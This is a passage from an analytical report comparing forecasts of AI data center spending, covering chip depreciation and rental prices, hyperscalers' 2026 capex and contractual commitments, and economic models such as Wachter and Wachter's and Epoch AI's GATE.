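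Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument by Brightman, another critic of the hyperscalers' accounting. Brightman considers equipment obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. Brightman thinks AI hardware reaches that point well before the five or six years that companies assume in their accounts.

This is a sensible test of whether the chip was worth buying, but it doesn't determine when the owner will replace it. Suppose a chip has to bring in $10,000 a year to cover all three costs, including $2,000 to run it. If its revenue falls to $5,000, it has become a bad investment, but switching it off would still lose the owner $3,000 a year because the purchase price is gone either way. A chip can therefore be a bad investment for years without adding to global spending on replacements.

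Burry's accusation of misreporting is a separate matter, and Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded by it. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the time a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. Annual depreciation also depends on how much the company expects to get for the chip when it stops using it. If one company plans to sell a $50,000 chip for $20,000 after three years, and another plans to run it for five years until it is worthless, both should record $10,000 of depreciation a year.

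Cooper adds that a company that assumes unrealistically long lives for its equipment will eventually record higher depreciation, or a loss when it retires the equipment early. That gives companies some reason to be realistic, but perhaps not a strong one, because the higher profits come first. Cooper also concedes that companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors.

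Cooper is more worried about the accounting rules. International rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but US rules don't. And when a company changes its estimate of how long an asset will last, it adjusts depreciation only for future years. A $6,000 server with an estimated six-year life has $3,000 left to depreciate after three years. If the company then decides that the server will last only four years, it charges the whole $3,000 in the fourth year and leaves the first three years' profits unchanged. The National Law Review points out that US rules would also allow larger charges in the early years, but hyperscalers generally charge the same amount every year. Depreciation is therefore a poor guide to what a company will have to spend next.

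That spending could be higher than depreciation even if the accounts are honest. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates the cost of a company's existing chips from the spending it needs to keep its place in the market. A cloud company whose rivals have faster chips may have to buy them too, even though its old ones still work. Rajgopal also warns that quick replacement doesn't prove the old chips have lost their value, because the company may use them for other tasks.

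### What older chips still earn

The main reply to Burry is that old chips can do other work. Training the most advanced models requires the newest hardware, but Lee and Greenbaum list many less demanding jobs, including some inference, producing artificial training data, and computing in emerging markets. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can also keep old hardware productive for longer.

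Rental prices support this reply. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and its successor, the H100, in 2022. In the spring of 2026, Lee and Greenbaum found that both still rented for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The transaction price is the better guide to what an owner earns, because the advertised median came from only 36 listings and customers may negotiate discounts.

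Even the lower rent is far above the cost of electricity. If an H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 15 cents an hour. If the rent fell by three-quarters, to 69 cents an hour, it would still be more than four times the cost of electricity. Staff, space and repairs also cost money, but an owner with spare power capacity would have little reason to switch the chip off.

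Resale prices would be more direct evidence of what an old chip is worth, because a buyer has to consider all the chip's future earnings. But Rajgopal notes that few used AI chips are sold, and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts.

Physical wear is harder to judge. Lee and Greenbaum list it among the limits on a chip's life but give no failure rates. A100 rents don't show how many of those chips have broken down, because only working ones are still on the rental market.

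Lee and Greenbaum leave open whether high rents reflect a shortage or lasting value. Shortage is probably a large part of the reason. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of delays in getting capacity from other companies, according to Fitzgerald. Memory chips have been so scarce that Meta reportedly chose to run some non-AI servers for seven years instead of the usual six. When new equipment is hard to get, customers pay more for old equipment and owners keep it longer.

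Even in a shortage, customers wouldn't rent chips they had no use for. They are doing real work on four-year-old H100s and six-year-old A100s, and much of that work would presumably still be worth doing at lower prices. Rents in 2026 are therefore good evidence that these chips can remain useful for five or six years, but much weaker evidence of what they will earn once supply catches up. Chips bought in 2026 may not last as long, since newer chips could improve faster than the A100's successors did.

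If electricity remained scarce, the end of the chip shortage could even lead owners to replace chips sooner. One megawatt can run about 670 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, which would earn $16 million a year if customers rented them around the clock at $2.74 an hour per chip. If new chips did four times as much work with the same power and the price of computing halved, the same megawatt would earn $32 million a year with new chips but only $8 million with the old ones. The new equipment would cost $25 million to $27 million, so the extra income would cover the switch in a little over a year, before other costs. Unless owners had enough spare power to run both sets of chips, they would have good reason to replace the old ones while they still worked.

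## What companies are spending and have contracted to spend

Most AI chips are still too new to need replacing. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that global AI investment since 2022 will reach about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, with more than half of it made that year. PwC's forecast for the next few years therefore depends more on how fast companies add chips than on how long the chips last. The companies' own accounts are the best evidence of that pace.

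### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That is 84% more than a year earlier, and about what they would have spent in ten months at their 2024 pace. They plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion for the full year, up from the little over $640 billion they had planned in January.

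| | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Left for the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | about $43 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | over $50 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | $49–59 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | $205–225 billion |

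In the last column, Microsoft's figure is its own forecast. Alphabet's and Meta's figures are what they would have to spend to reach their plans, and Amazon's is roughly what remains of the total.

The companies' own statements mostly agree with these numbers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the full-year and fourth-quarter forecasts that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave analysts. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same $51.4 billion for Alphabet, and *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) cites Meta's financial report for the $34.91 billion figure. For the year to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. The difference, $210.7 billion, is what it spent on property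 and equipment, net of sales and incentives.

Only the figure for Amazon's third quarter is somewhat uncertain. Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion, while *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with analysts, gives $75.9 billion. The figures probably differ because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit.

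The table also implies that Amazon would have to cut its spending almost in half after a record quarter, while the other three speed up. Finance leases explain a few billion dollars of the drop, because Amazon's plan covers only cash spending. But Amazon repeated the $220 billion figure at the end of October, when it already knew its third-quarter total, so it presumably expects a drop.

### What the capex figures mix together

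AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the company's record $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter. (Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which doesn't fit those amounts.) Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that Amazon's capex outside AWS rose from about $11 billion in the second quarter to nearly $28 billion in the third. That rise makes up more than 40% of the four companies' combined increase, and Fitzgerald doesn't explain it.

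Amazon's capital budget includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and the company also builds warehouses. The semiconductors may well go into data centers, but the rest won't. If none of the $28 billion went into data centers, then data centers received at most 87% of what the four companies spent.

Leases can cause the same building to be counted twice. Meta's capex figure includes principal payments on finance leases, which are installments on property it already uses. If a landlord spends $1 billion on a data center and Meta pays off the same $1 billion over the life of a lease, their combined capex is $2 billion for one building.

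Joint projects can keep data center spending out of hyperscalers' capex. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished sites. Meta must contribute about $8 billion, and outside investors provide the other $33 billion. PwC's total should include the full $41 billion, but most of it may never appear in any hyperscaler's capex.

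Higher spending also doesn't always mean more computers. Particle.news' *Tech Giants Map $725 Billion AI Buildout* reported that Microsoft had set its 2026 capex at $190 billion, with $25 billion (13%) of that tied to more expensive components. Microsoft's figure has since come down to $170 billion. PwC's use of real dollars wouldn't remove the effect of higher component prices, because it adjusts for general inflation and not for a jump in the price of one kind of product.

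Companies also pay for much of their capacity before it opens. In a year of heavy early payments, spending makes growth in capacity look stronger than it is, and the following year's spending may make it look weaker.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate of $1 trillion

Goldman Sachs tried to correct for several of these problems. It started from the forecast that analysts most often quote, $794 billion of capex by US hyperscalers in 2026, and made four main changes:

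- It added other listed companies with a stake in AI, in the US and abroad, and used media reports to estimate spending by important private companies.
- It subtracted what the US hyperscalers spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It treated foreign and less directly involved companies the same way, but counted all the capex of the private companies.
- It left out finance leases where it could, to avoid counting the same hardware twice.
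- It used the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the investment takes place in the US.

The resulting estimate was about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the US. The usual figure for hyperscaler spending therefore understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount.

Subtracting 2022 spending is a rough way to estimate AI spending. If a company spent $60 billion in 2022 and $200 billion in 2026, Goldman Sachs would count the $140 billion increase as AI spending, even if $20 billion of it went to warehouses and satellites. Goldman Sachs acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to verify and that some double counting may remain.

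Two cross-checks support the estimate. One compares the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out with what analysts projected for them in 2022. The other uses government investment data and international trade data. Both also give about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the US. Neither starts from the capex reports, so a lease that two companies both recorded shouldn't distort them in the same way.

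PwC's $800 billion estimate for 2026 is a fifth smaller than Goldman Sachs's AI-only total, even though PwC includes data centers of every kind. Differences in what the two totals cover may explain part of the gap. Goldman Sachs includes Korean companies with a stake in AI, which probably means some memory-chip factories, and PwC doesn't count factories.

If 87% of the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend goes into data centers, that is about $620 billion in 2025 dollars, assuming 3% inflation. PwC's figure then leaves about $180 billion for Oracle, the Chinese companies, the neoclouds, and every enterprise and government. That seems low, but PwC's starting point isn't wildly wrong.

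### Forecasts for 2027

PwC and other forecasters disagree much more about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly," though both are already spending more than their operations bring in. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts the company would keep "investing aggressively." Meta also plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment. Hood said that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

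None of those statements includes a dollar amount. But if the four companies kept spending at their third-quarter rate, they would spend about $840 billion in 2027, more than PwC estimates the whole world will spend in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, which would require growth of about 37%.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects faster growth. It forecasts that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the five hyperscalers and four Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance (which owns TikTok) and Tencent. TrendForce has raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

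TrendForce's figure for 2026 looks high. It is 106% above the 2025 figure, which implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. According to Particle.news, the four largest American companies spent $410 billion that year, which leaves $55 billion for the other five. The same four plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, which leaves about $227 billion for the others, four times as much as the year before. That increase is hard to believe, so TrendForce probably defines capex differently or expects the big four to exceed their plans.

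A lower starting point wouldn't close the gap with PwC, because 60% growth from $850 billion would still give $1.36 trillion. Goldman Sachs' method gives a similar figure, with AI investment rising from 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, which is $1.4 trillion or slightly more.

PwC estimates that world spending on AI infrastructure will rise from $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030. If it rises smoothly, it will be about $870 billion in 2027. TrendForce expects nine companies alone to spend over 70% more than that in 2027, which is also more than PwC's world total for 2030.

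### If spending stays at its 2027 level

If annual spending reaches the $1.5 trillion TrendForce forecasts for 2027 and stays there through 2050, those 24 years will total $36 trillion. Adding 2026 brings the total to about $37 trillion, over $5 trillion more than PwC's central estimate.

PwC estimates that annual spending will reach $1.8 trillion by 2050. After $957 billion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027, its total leaves $29.1 trillion for the remaining 23 years, an average of $1.27 trillion a year. Spending would therefore have to fall after 2027 before rising to the 2050 level. For example, it could drop to about $730 billion in 2028 and then climb steadily. It could also fall more gradually, but it would then have to stay low for longer.

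This comparison is unfair to PwC in two ways. First, TrendForce's figures aren't adjusted for inflation, while PwC's are in 2025 dollars. At 3% inflation, $1.5 trillion in 2027 is worth about $1.41 trillion in 2025 dollars, which lowers the total with flat spending to about $35 trillion. Second, some of the money goes to things other than data centers. If that share were 20%, the total would fall further, to about $28 trillion, which is less than PwC's $31.6 trillion.

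The comparison also understates spending in one respect, because it includes only nine companies. Neoclouds, property developers, governments and ordinary enterprises also build and equip data centers.

Looking only as far as 2030 avoids most of the guesswork about later decades. PwC's estimate of $1.1 trillion for that year is 78% of the $1.41 trillion in capex forecast for the nine companies in 2027. Spending could therefore avoid a fall between 2027 and 2030 only if the nine companies put no more than 78% of their 2027 capex into data centers and nobody else spent anything. Amazon's accounts suggest that the share for the big four is about 87%, and other buyers are certainly spending something. If the 2027 forecast is right, PwC's central scenario implies that spending will fall within three years. Early payments could explain a little of that fall, if companies pay in 2027 for equipment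 that would otherwise show up in later years.

Such a fall is possible because nearly all of today's spending adds capacity rather than maintaining what already exists. Goldman Sachs counts $1.8 trillion of AI investment up to 2026, and another $1.4 trillion in 2027 would bring the total to $3.2 trillion. At PwC's current equipment share of 70%, about $2.2 trillion of that would be equipment, and replacing it every five years would cost about $450 billion a year. If companies stopped expanding after 2027 but kept every data center open, their annual spending on AI could fall by two-thirds.

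PwC could also be wrong about the next few years without being far wrong about the total. If spending stayed at $1.41 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, it would exceed PwC's smooth path by about $1.7 trillion, or between 5% and 6% of the $31.6 trillion total. The total depends much more on whether companies are still expanding in the 2030s.

### Contracts for later years

Signed contracts give some idea of spending after 2027. Purchase commitments oblige companies to buy equipment, energy or capacity later, and they don't count as capex yet. Companies also sign leases years before they move in. Neither appears as debt on the balance sheet. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares these obligations to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family owes the money in a sense, but wouldn't list it beside the mortgage.

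Alphabet has committed to spend the most. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of future leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found the same total, $1.08 trillion, in Alphabet's quarterly filing, with some payments due after 2031. Stanciuc reports that the total is nearly eight times what it was a year earlier.

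Alphabet's purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of its capex at the 2026 rate, but not all of them will become capex, because they include inventory and energy, which is a running cost. Alphabet sells computer systems built on its own AI chips (TPUs), so some of the parts it has agreed to buy will end up in other companies' data centers.

Several organizations have added up commitments across companies. Bloomberg counted about $2.4 trillion in July, as The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reported, and more than $3 trillion in October, according to Stanciuc. In between, Axios reported a count by the bank Morgan Stanley, and 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), a Chinese summary, reported one by the Wall Street Journal. The totals look alike but cover different groups:

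| Count | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $2.4 trillion |
| Wall Street Journal, August | The five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | about $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | $2.8 trillion |
| Bloomberg, October | The five hyperscalers | over $3 trillion |

The two August counts include chipmakers, whose orders overlap with their customers'. When Nvidia orders memory for accelerators that Amazon has already ordered from Nvidia, the same memory appears in both companies' commitments. Bloomberg's October count avoids this double counting and is the most useful of the four. It consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. But companies report their commitments differently, and some commitments, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content deals,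 aren't for data centers.

Lease commitments are especially hard to convert into capex because rent has to cover the landlord's financing as well as the building. A landlord who spends $1 billion on a building and wants it back over 20 years with a 7% return has to collect about $94 million a year. The tenant reports a total commitment of $1.9 billion for a building that cost $1 billion.

A short lease can make a company's disclosed commitments understate what it may end up paying. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of Hyperion, Meta's data center project in Louisiana. The joint venture that owns the site raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will start renting it in 2029 for an initial four years, which it can extend to 20. It has disclosed a commitment of about $12.3 billion for the first four years, less than half of what the bonds raised. If Meta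 leaves before the 20 years are up, it has to compensate the bondholders for losses, but it considers this unlikely and doesn't record the possible cost.

Commitments are better evidence than a statement that spending will rise, because companies usually have to pay to get out of them. Spread evenly over five years, the $1.9 trillion of orders in Bloomberg's October count would come to $380 billion a year, nearly half of what PwC expects the world to spend in 2026. Some of those orders are for energy and content, but spending could collapse before 2030 only if suppliers released their customers from many contracts. Commitments are much less informative about the 2040s. Some of the leases run for 30 years, but a company can keep renting a building and put far less equipment in it.

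### Announced deals

News reports of individual deals and plans are weaker evidence than commitments in a filing. Semafor mentioned four alongside PwC's estimate in September. The American chipmaker Qualcomm announced a large AI chip deal with Amazon. TikTok was expanding its data centers in Finland as part of a $14 billion program across the European Union. Japan was investing another $60 billion to quadruple its data center capacity by 2033, and the Philippines was about to introduce an AI "master plan."

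The two programs with stated prices total $74 billion, about 9% of PwC's figure for 2026 alone, even though the Japanese money covers several years. Semafor gives no price for the Qualcomm deal, and a master plan doesn't commit anyone to buy anything.

Amazon's October results list Qualcomm, along with Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, among the companies that had signed new agreements with AWS since July. AWS mainly sells cloud computing, so Qualcomm may be the customer in this agreement, which would make it separate from any sale of chips to Amazon. The list confirms that the two companies are doing business, but not how many chips Amazon will buy. By October, AWS customers had signed up for $578 billion of services that AWS hadn't yet delivered, at least twice as much as a year earlier, according to 鲍.

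Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut $5 billion from its 2026 spending plan, which shows that even signed deals can be delayed. Microsoft has probably postponed that spending rather than canceled it, because it expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter and still couldn't meet demand.

Other deals lose a backer before anyone signs. In December 2025, Blue Owl pulled out of talks to help finance a $10 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a news review from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another investor could replace Blue Owl, so its withdrawal didn't necessarily cancel the project. But anyone totaling announced deals would have had to guess whether to keep counting the $10 billion.

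Adding up announcements would also count the same spending several times. Suppose Meta agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from AWS, Amazon orders $6 billion of chips to provide it, and the chipmaker orders $2 billion of memory. The three announcements total $18 billion, but only Amazon's $6 billion is data center capex. If Amazon installs the chips in Japan with help from the government's $60 billion, part of the $6 billion is also counted in a fourth announcement.

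## What other forecasts and economic models say

Company plans and contracts contain little information about spending after 2027, so the best way to check PwC's figure for 2030 is against other forecasts. Lee and Greenbaum tested chip lives as part of a wider estimate of AI spending through 2031, which they built up from expected chip sales. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) starts from how much data center capacity customers will want. JLL also starts from capacity, and Milburn (2026) reported JLL's total in *Data centre outlook 2026*.

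| Forecast | Date | Period | What it counts | Starting point | Total | Yearly figure near 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | September 2026 | 2026–50 | All data centers | Economic growth and digital adoption | $31.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion in 2030 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | May 2026 | 2026–31 | AI chips, their buildings and new power supply | Expected Nvidia sales | $7.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion in 2031 |
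| McKinsey | 2025 | To 2030 | All data centers, plus power generation | Gigawatts of demand | $6.7 trillion | $1.1–1.3 trillion on average |
| JLL, from Milburn | January 2026 | Five years to 2030 | All data centers | Gigawatts of capacity | $3 trillion | $600 billion on average |

The credit rating agency Moody's also expects about $3 trillion by 2030, while the research firm Omdia expects over $1.6 trillion in 2030 alone.

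Most of these firms benefit if people expect many data centers to be built. PwC and McKinsey sell advice, JLL earns fees from property, and Goldman Sachs arranges finance for large companies. Nvidia, whose expected sales underlie Lee and Greenbaum's estimate, sells the chips. But the firms with more to gain don't obviously make larger forecasts. JLL has as much to gain from new data centers as anyone, and its total is less than half of McKinsey's.

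### How the rivals reach their totals

Lee and Greenbaum's figures for 2026 show how their method works. Their depreciation estimates imply that companies buy about $495 billion of computing equipment that year. They assume that Nvidia gets 75% of the money, so Wall Street analysts must have expected it to sell about $370 billion. The rest follows from a few prices:

- At $80,500 per GPU, $495 billion buys about 6.1 million GPUs.
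- At 3 kilowatts each, those GPUs draw about 18 GW.
- Existing buildings can house 15% of them. New buildings for the other 85%, at $15 million per MW, cost about $235 billion.
- Cooling and other overheads raise the power needed to 22 GW. New supply at $2,500 per kilowatt costs about $55 billion.

These add up to $785 billion, close to the $765 billion that Lee and Greenbaum publish.

Because the estimate scales up from Nvidia's sales, it is very sensitive to Nvidia's share of the market. If the true share were 60%, the estimate would rise from $7.6 trillion to $9.5 trillion. If it were 90%, the estimate would fall to $6.3 trillion. The share could easily change, since Amazon and Alphabet design their own chips.

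Like PwC, Lee and Greenbaum mostly assume that if buyers switched to cheaper chips, they would spend the savings on more computing, leaving total spending about the same. Competitors have a lot of room to undercut Nvidia, which keeps roughly 75% of the price of a data center GPU as gross profit. Lee and Greenbaum describe their work as a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

McKinsey estimates that AI will need 156 GW of capacity by 2030, of which 125 GW has yet to open. It puts the cost at $5.2 trillion, and adds $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. It also gives a lower and a higher case for AI:

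| McKinsey's case | AI capacity added | Cost | Cost per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Main case | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

In McKinsey's three cases, the cost per gigawatt falls as capacity rises, which is odd for an industry that is short of equipment. All three fit a formula of $33 billion per new gigawatt plus a fixed $1.1 trillion. McKinsey doesn't explain the fixed part, but replacing the equipment in the 31 GW of AI capacity that already existed would account for most of it. That would cost about $0.8 trillion at JLL's upper price of $25 million per MW.

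McKinsey wrote in 2025 that investment was lagging behind demand because chief executives couldn't see far enough ahead to commit. Executives have since become much less hesitant. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion. Even if none of McKinsey's $5.2 trillion was spent in 2025, subtracting the 2026 estimate leaves $4.2 trillion, or $1.05 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. McKinsey's main case thus requires almost no growth after 2026, while its accelerated case requires about $1.7 trillion a year.

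### How much the forecasts really disagree

JLL's total seems to be low mainly because it leaves out replacement equipment. JLL expects capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, and $1.2 trillion of its $3 trillion is for property. This is $12.4 million per new megawatt, close to JLL's average building cost. The other $1.8 trillion is $18.6 million per new megawatt, roughly the cost of filling the new buildings once with a mix of AI and ordinary equipment.

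JLL's total seems to leave nothing for the 103 GW of capacity that already exists. Replacing all the equipment in that capacity once in five years, at the same price, would add $1.9 trillion and bring JLL's total to $4.9 trillion. PwC's figures imply $4.7 trillion for 2026 to 2030 if spending grows smoothly. The true addition would be smaller, because much of the old equipment is cheaper than AI hardware, but it would still close a large part of the gap between the two estimates.

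The gap between PwC's and McKinsey's estimates may also be mostly due to scope. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion includes $1.5 trillion for a category that combines cooling and electrical equipment, which PwC includes, with power plants and transmission lines, which PwC almost certainly excludes. Depending on how much of the $1.5 trillion is for power plants and transmission lines, this could explain up to three-quarters of the $2 trillion gap. McKinsey's period may also include 2025.

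Lee and Greenbaum's estimate is harder to reconcile with PwC's. If PwC's spending keeps growing smoothly, it reaches $5.8 trillion by the end of 2031. The two totals can then be put on roughly the same basis in three steps:

| 2026–31 | Lee and Greenbaum | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting totals | $7.6 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| Without new power supply | $7.0 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| In 2025 dollars, at 3% inflation | $6.3 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
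| Without ordinary computing | $6.3 trillion | $4.3 trillion |

The last step uses McKinsey's $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing, since PwC doesn't publish its own figure. This step matters most because Lee and Greenbaum count only AI. It widens the gap that the first two adjustments narrowed, leaving Lee and Greenbaum's total almost 50% higher than PwC's.

Recent evidence favors the higher figure. Lee and Greenbaum used analysts' forecasts from March 2026, and companies have since raised their spending plans. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is higher still. But analysts base their forecasts for Nvidia largely on what its customers say they will spend, so Lee and Greenbaum's estimate isn't fully independent of the company plans it seems to confirm.

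The other forecasts also cover a period that accounts for less than a fifth of PwC's total. There are no sales forecasts or construction pipelines to compare for the years after 2031, and any estimate for those years depends much more on how AI affects the economy.

### Working backward from investment

Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by asking which tasks it can do. Daron Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic, concluded in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter instead work from investment data in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper released in June 2026. They assume that the five hyperscalers are not wasting their money, and calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify their spending.

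The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the normal cost of replacing old equipment. If equipment lasts four years, the companies must have owned equipment worth four times that amount, or $620 billion.

A company should keep buying equipment until the last piece earns only enough to cover its depreciation and the return that investors require. Wachter and Wachter set these at 25% and 15% a year, so the last $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year. If AI makes equipment more productive, more of it can earn that much. In their model, companies want twice as much equipment if productivity doubles.

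Wachter and Wachter put total spending from 2024 through 2027 at $2.45 trillion, including their own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. In the model, that money pays for three things:

- $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year.
- $1.05 trillion expands the stock from $620 billion to $1.67 trillion.
- $1.25 trillion replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

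The stock of equipment grows 2.7-fold, so the companies are behaving as if AI had made this part of the economy 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter call this a boom.

They then allow for more booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. That gives three scenarios. The last column shows what the companies would spend from 2031 through 2050 if their yearly investment stayed flat:

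| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Gain in US output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 | Total, 2031–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion | $8.8 trillion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion | $23.7 trillion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion | $63.8 trillion |

PwC's figures leave about $26.9 trillion for the same twenty years, slightly more than the middle scenario. The two aren't strictly comparable, because PwC includes ordinary computing and every other company in the world. Wachter and Wachter also put the chance of another boom at 4% in each year after 2030, and such a boom would raise their totals.

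In the moderate scenario, investment falls by 60%, from $1.09 trillion a year to $441 billion, even though AI turns out to be exactly as productive as the companies believed in 2027. It falls because the companies have stopped expanding.

### What investment can't reveal

Wachter and Wachter's method measures what managers believe, and managers can all be too optimistic at the same time. Wachter and Wachter accept that companies can be wrong, and write that the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the boom doesn't arrive.

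If five competing companies each spend enough to win the whole market, their combined spending will be too high even if each one's bet is reasonable. Wachter and Wachter check this by calculating what each company would have to believe if it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon would have to expect productivity to double, and Oracle would have to expect it to rise sixfold. Every company seems to expect a large jump, but the wide range of these estimates suggests that spending also reflects each company's ambitions and starting point.

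The estimate of 2.7 is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the formula would give 2.4. If their buildings and equipment lost 15% of their value each year instead of 25%, it would give 2.2. Wachter and Wachter also don't adjust for prices, so a rise in the price of memory chips makes the companies appear more optimistic about AI.

The later booms are mostly assumed. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, a summary of the work, says that investment is a good measure of what AI companies believe, but that estimating productivity from it requires assumptions about boom probabilities, market power and adjustment costs. Wachter and Wachter chose a boom probability of 50% because it expresses the greatest uncertainty, and no data support it over 20% or 80%. At 20%, the chance of the moderate scenario would rise from 25%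 to 64%.

The 4% yearly chance of a boom in later years comes from the stock market. Low dividends relative to share prices imply that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% chance of a boom each year would produce that growth in the AI sector. But the dividends are those of the whole S&P 500, an index of large American companies, many of which prefer to return cash by buying back shares. Counting buybacks would lower the implied growth rate.

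Wachter and Wachter's conversion of dollars into electricity is the weakest part of their analysis. They value equipment and buildings at $12.5 billion per GW, so their moderate scenario ends with 141 GW. McKinsey's AI figures work out to $42 billion per GW, and Lee and Greenbaum's prices to about $45 billion. At $40 billion per GW, which Wachter and Wachter cite as a high estimate, the same money would provide only 44 GW.

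### If AI could do most work

Wachter and Wachter ask what would justify current spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much the world should spend if AI could eventually do everyone's job, using the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model it introduced in *GATE* (2025).

GATE has three linked parts. In the first, investment pays for chips and for research that improves both hardware and AI methods. In the second, AI trained with more computing power can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the computing power not used for training runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. In the third, digital workers, humans, ordinary capital and natural resources produce the world's output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

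*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates how much an imaginary planner would invest in AI to give the average household the best possible consumption over time. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. This is almost four-fifths of what PwC expects the world to spend on AI infrastructure over 25 years.

The figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do work worth that much, getting it one year sooner would be worth up to $50 trillion. The planner could therefore justify spending an extra $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months, before counting running costs.

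In GATE, the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, compared with about 3% in recent history. The model includes what economists call a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest of the economy. If AI did all the design and paperwork for a house but people still had to lay the bricks, the supply of bricklayers would limit the number of houses. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little this effect slowed growth.

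Potlogea and Ho don't believe all of this themselves. The standard settings predict growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They tried to make the model more realistic by adding three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI don't move to another one.

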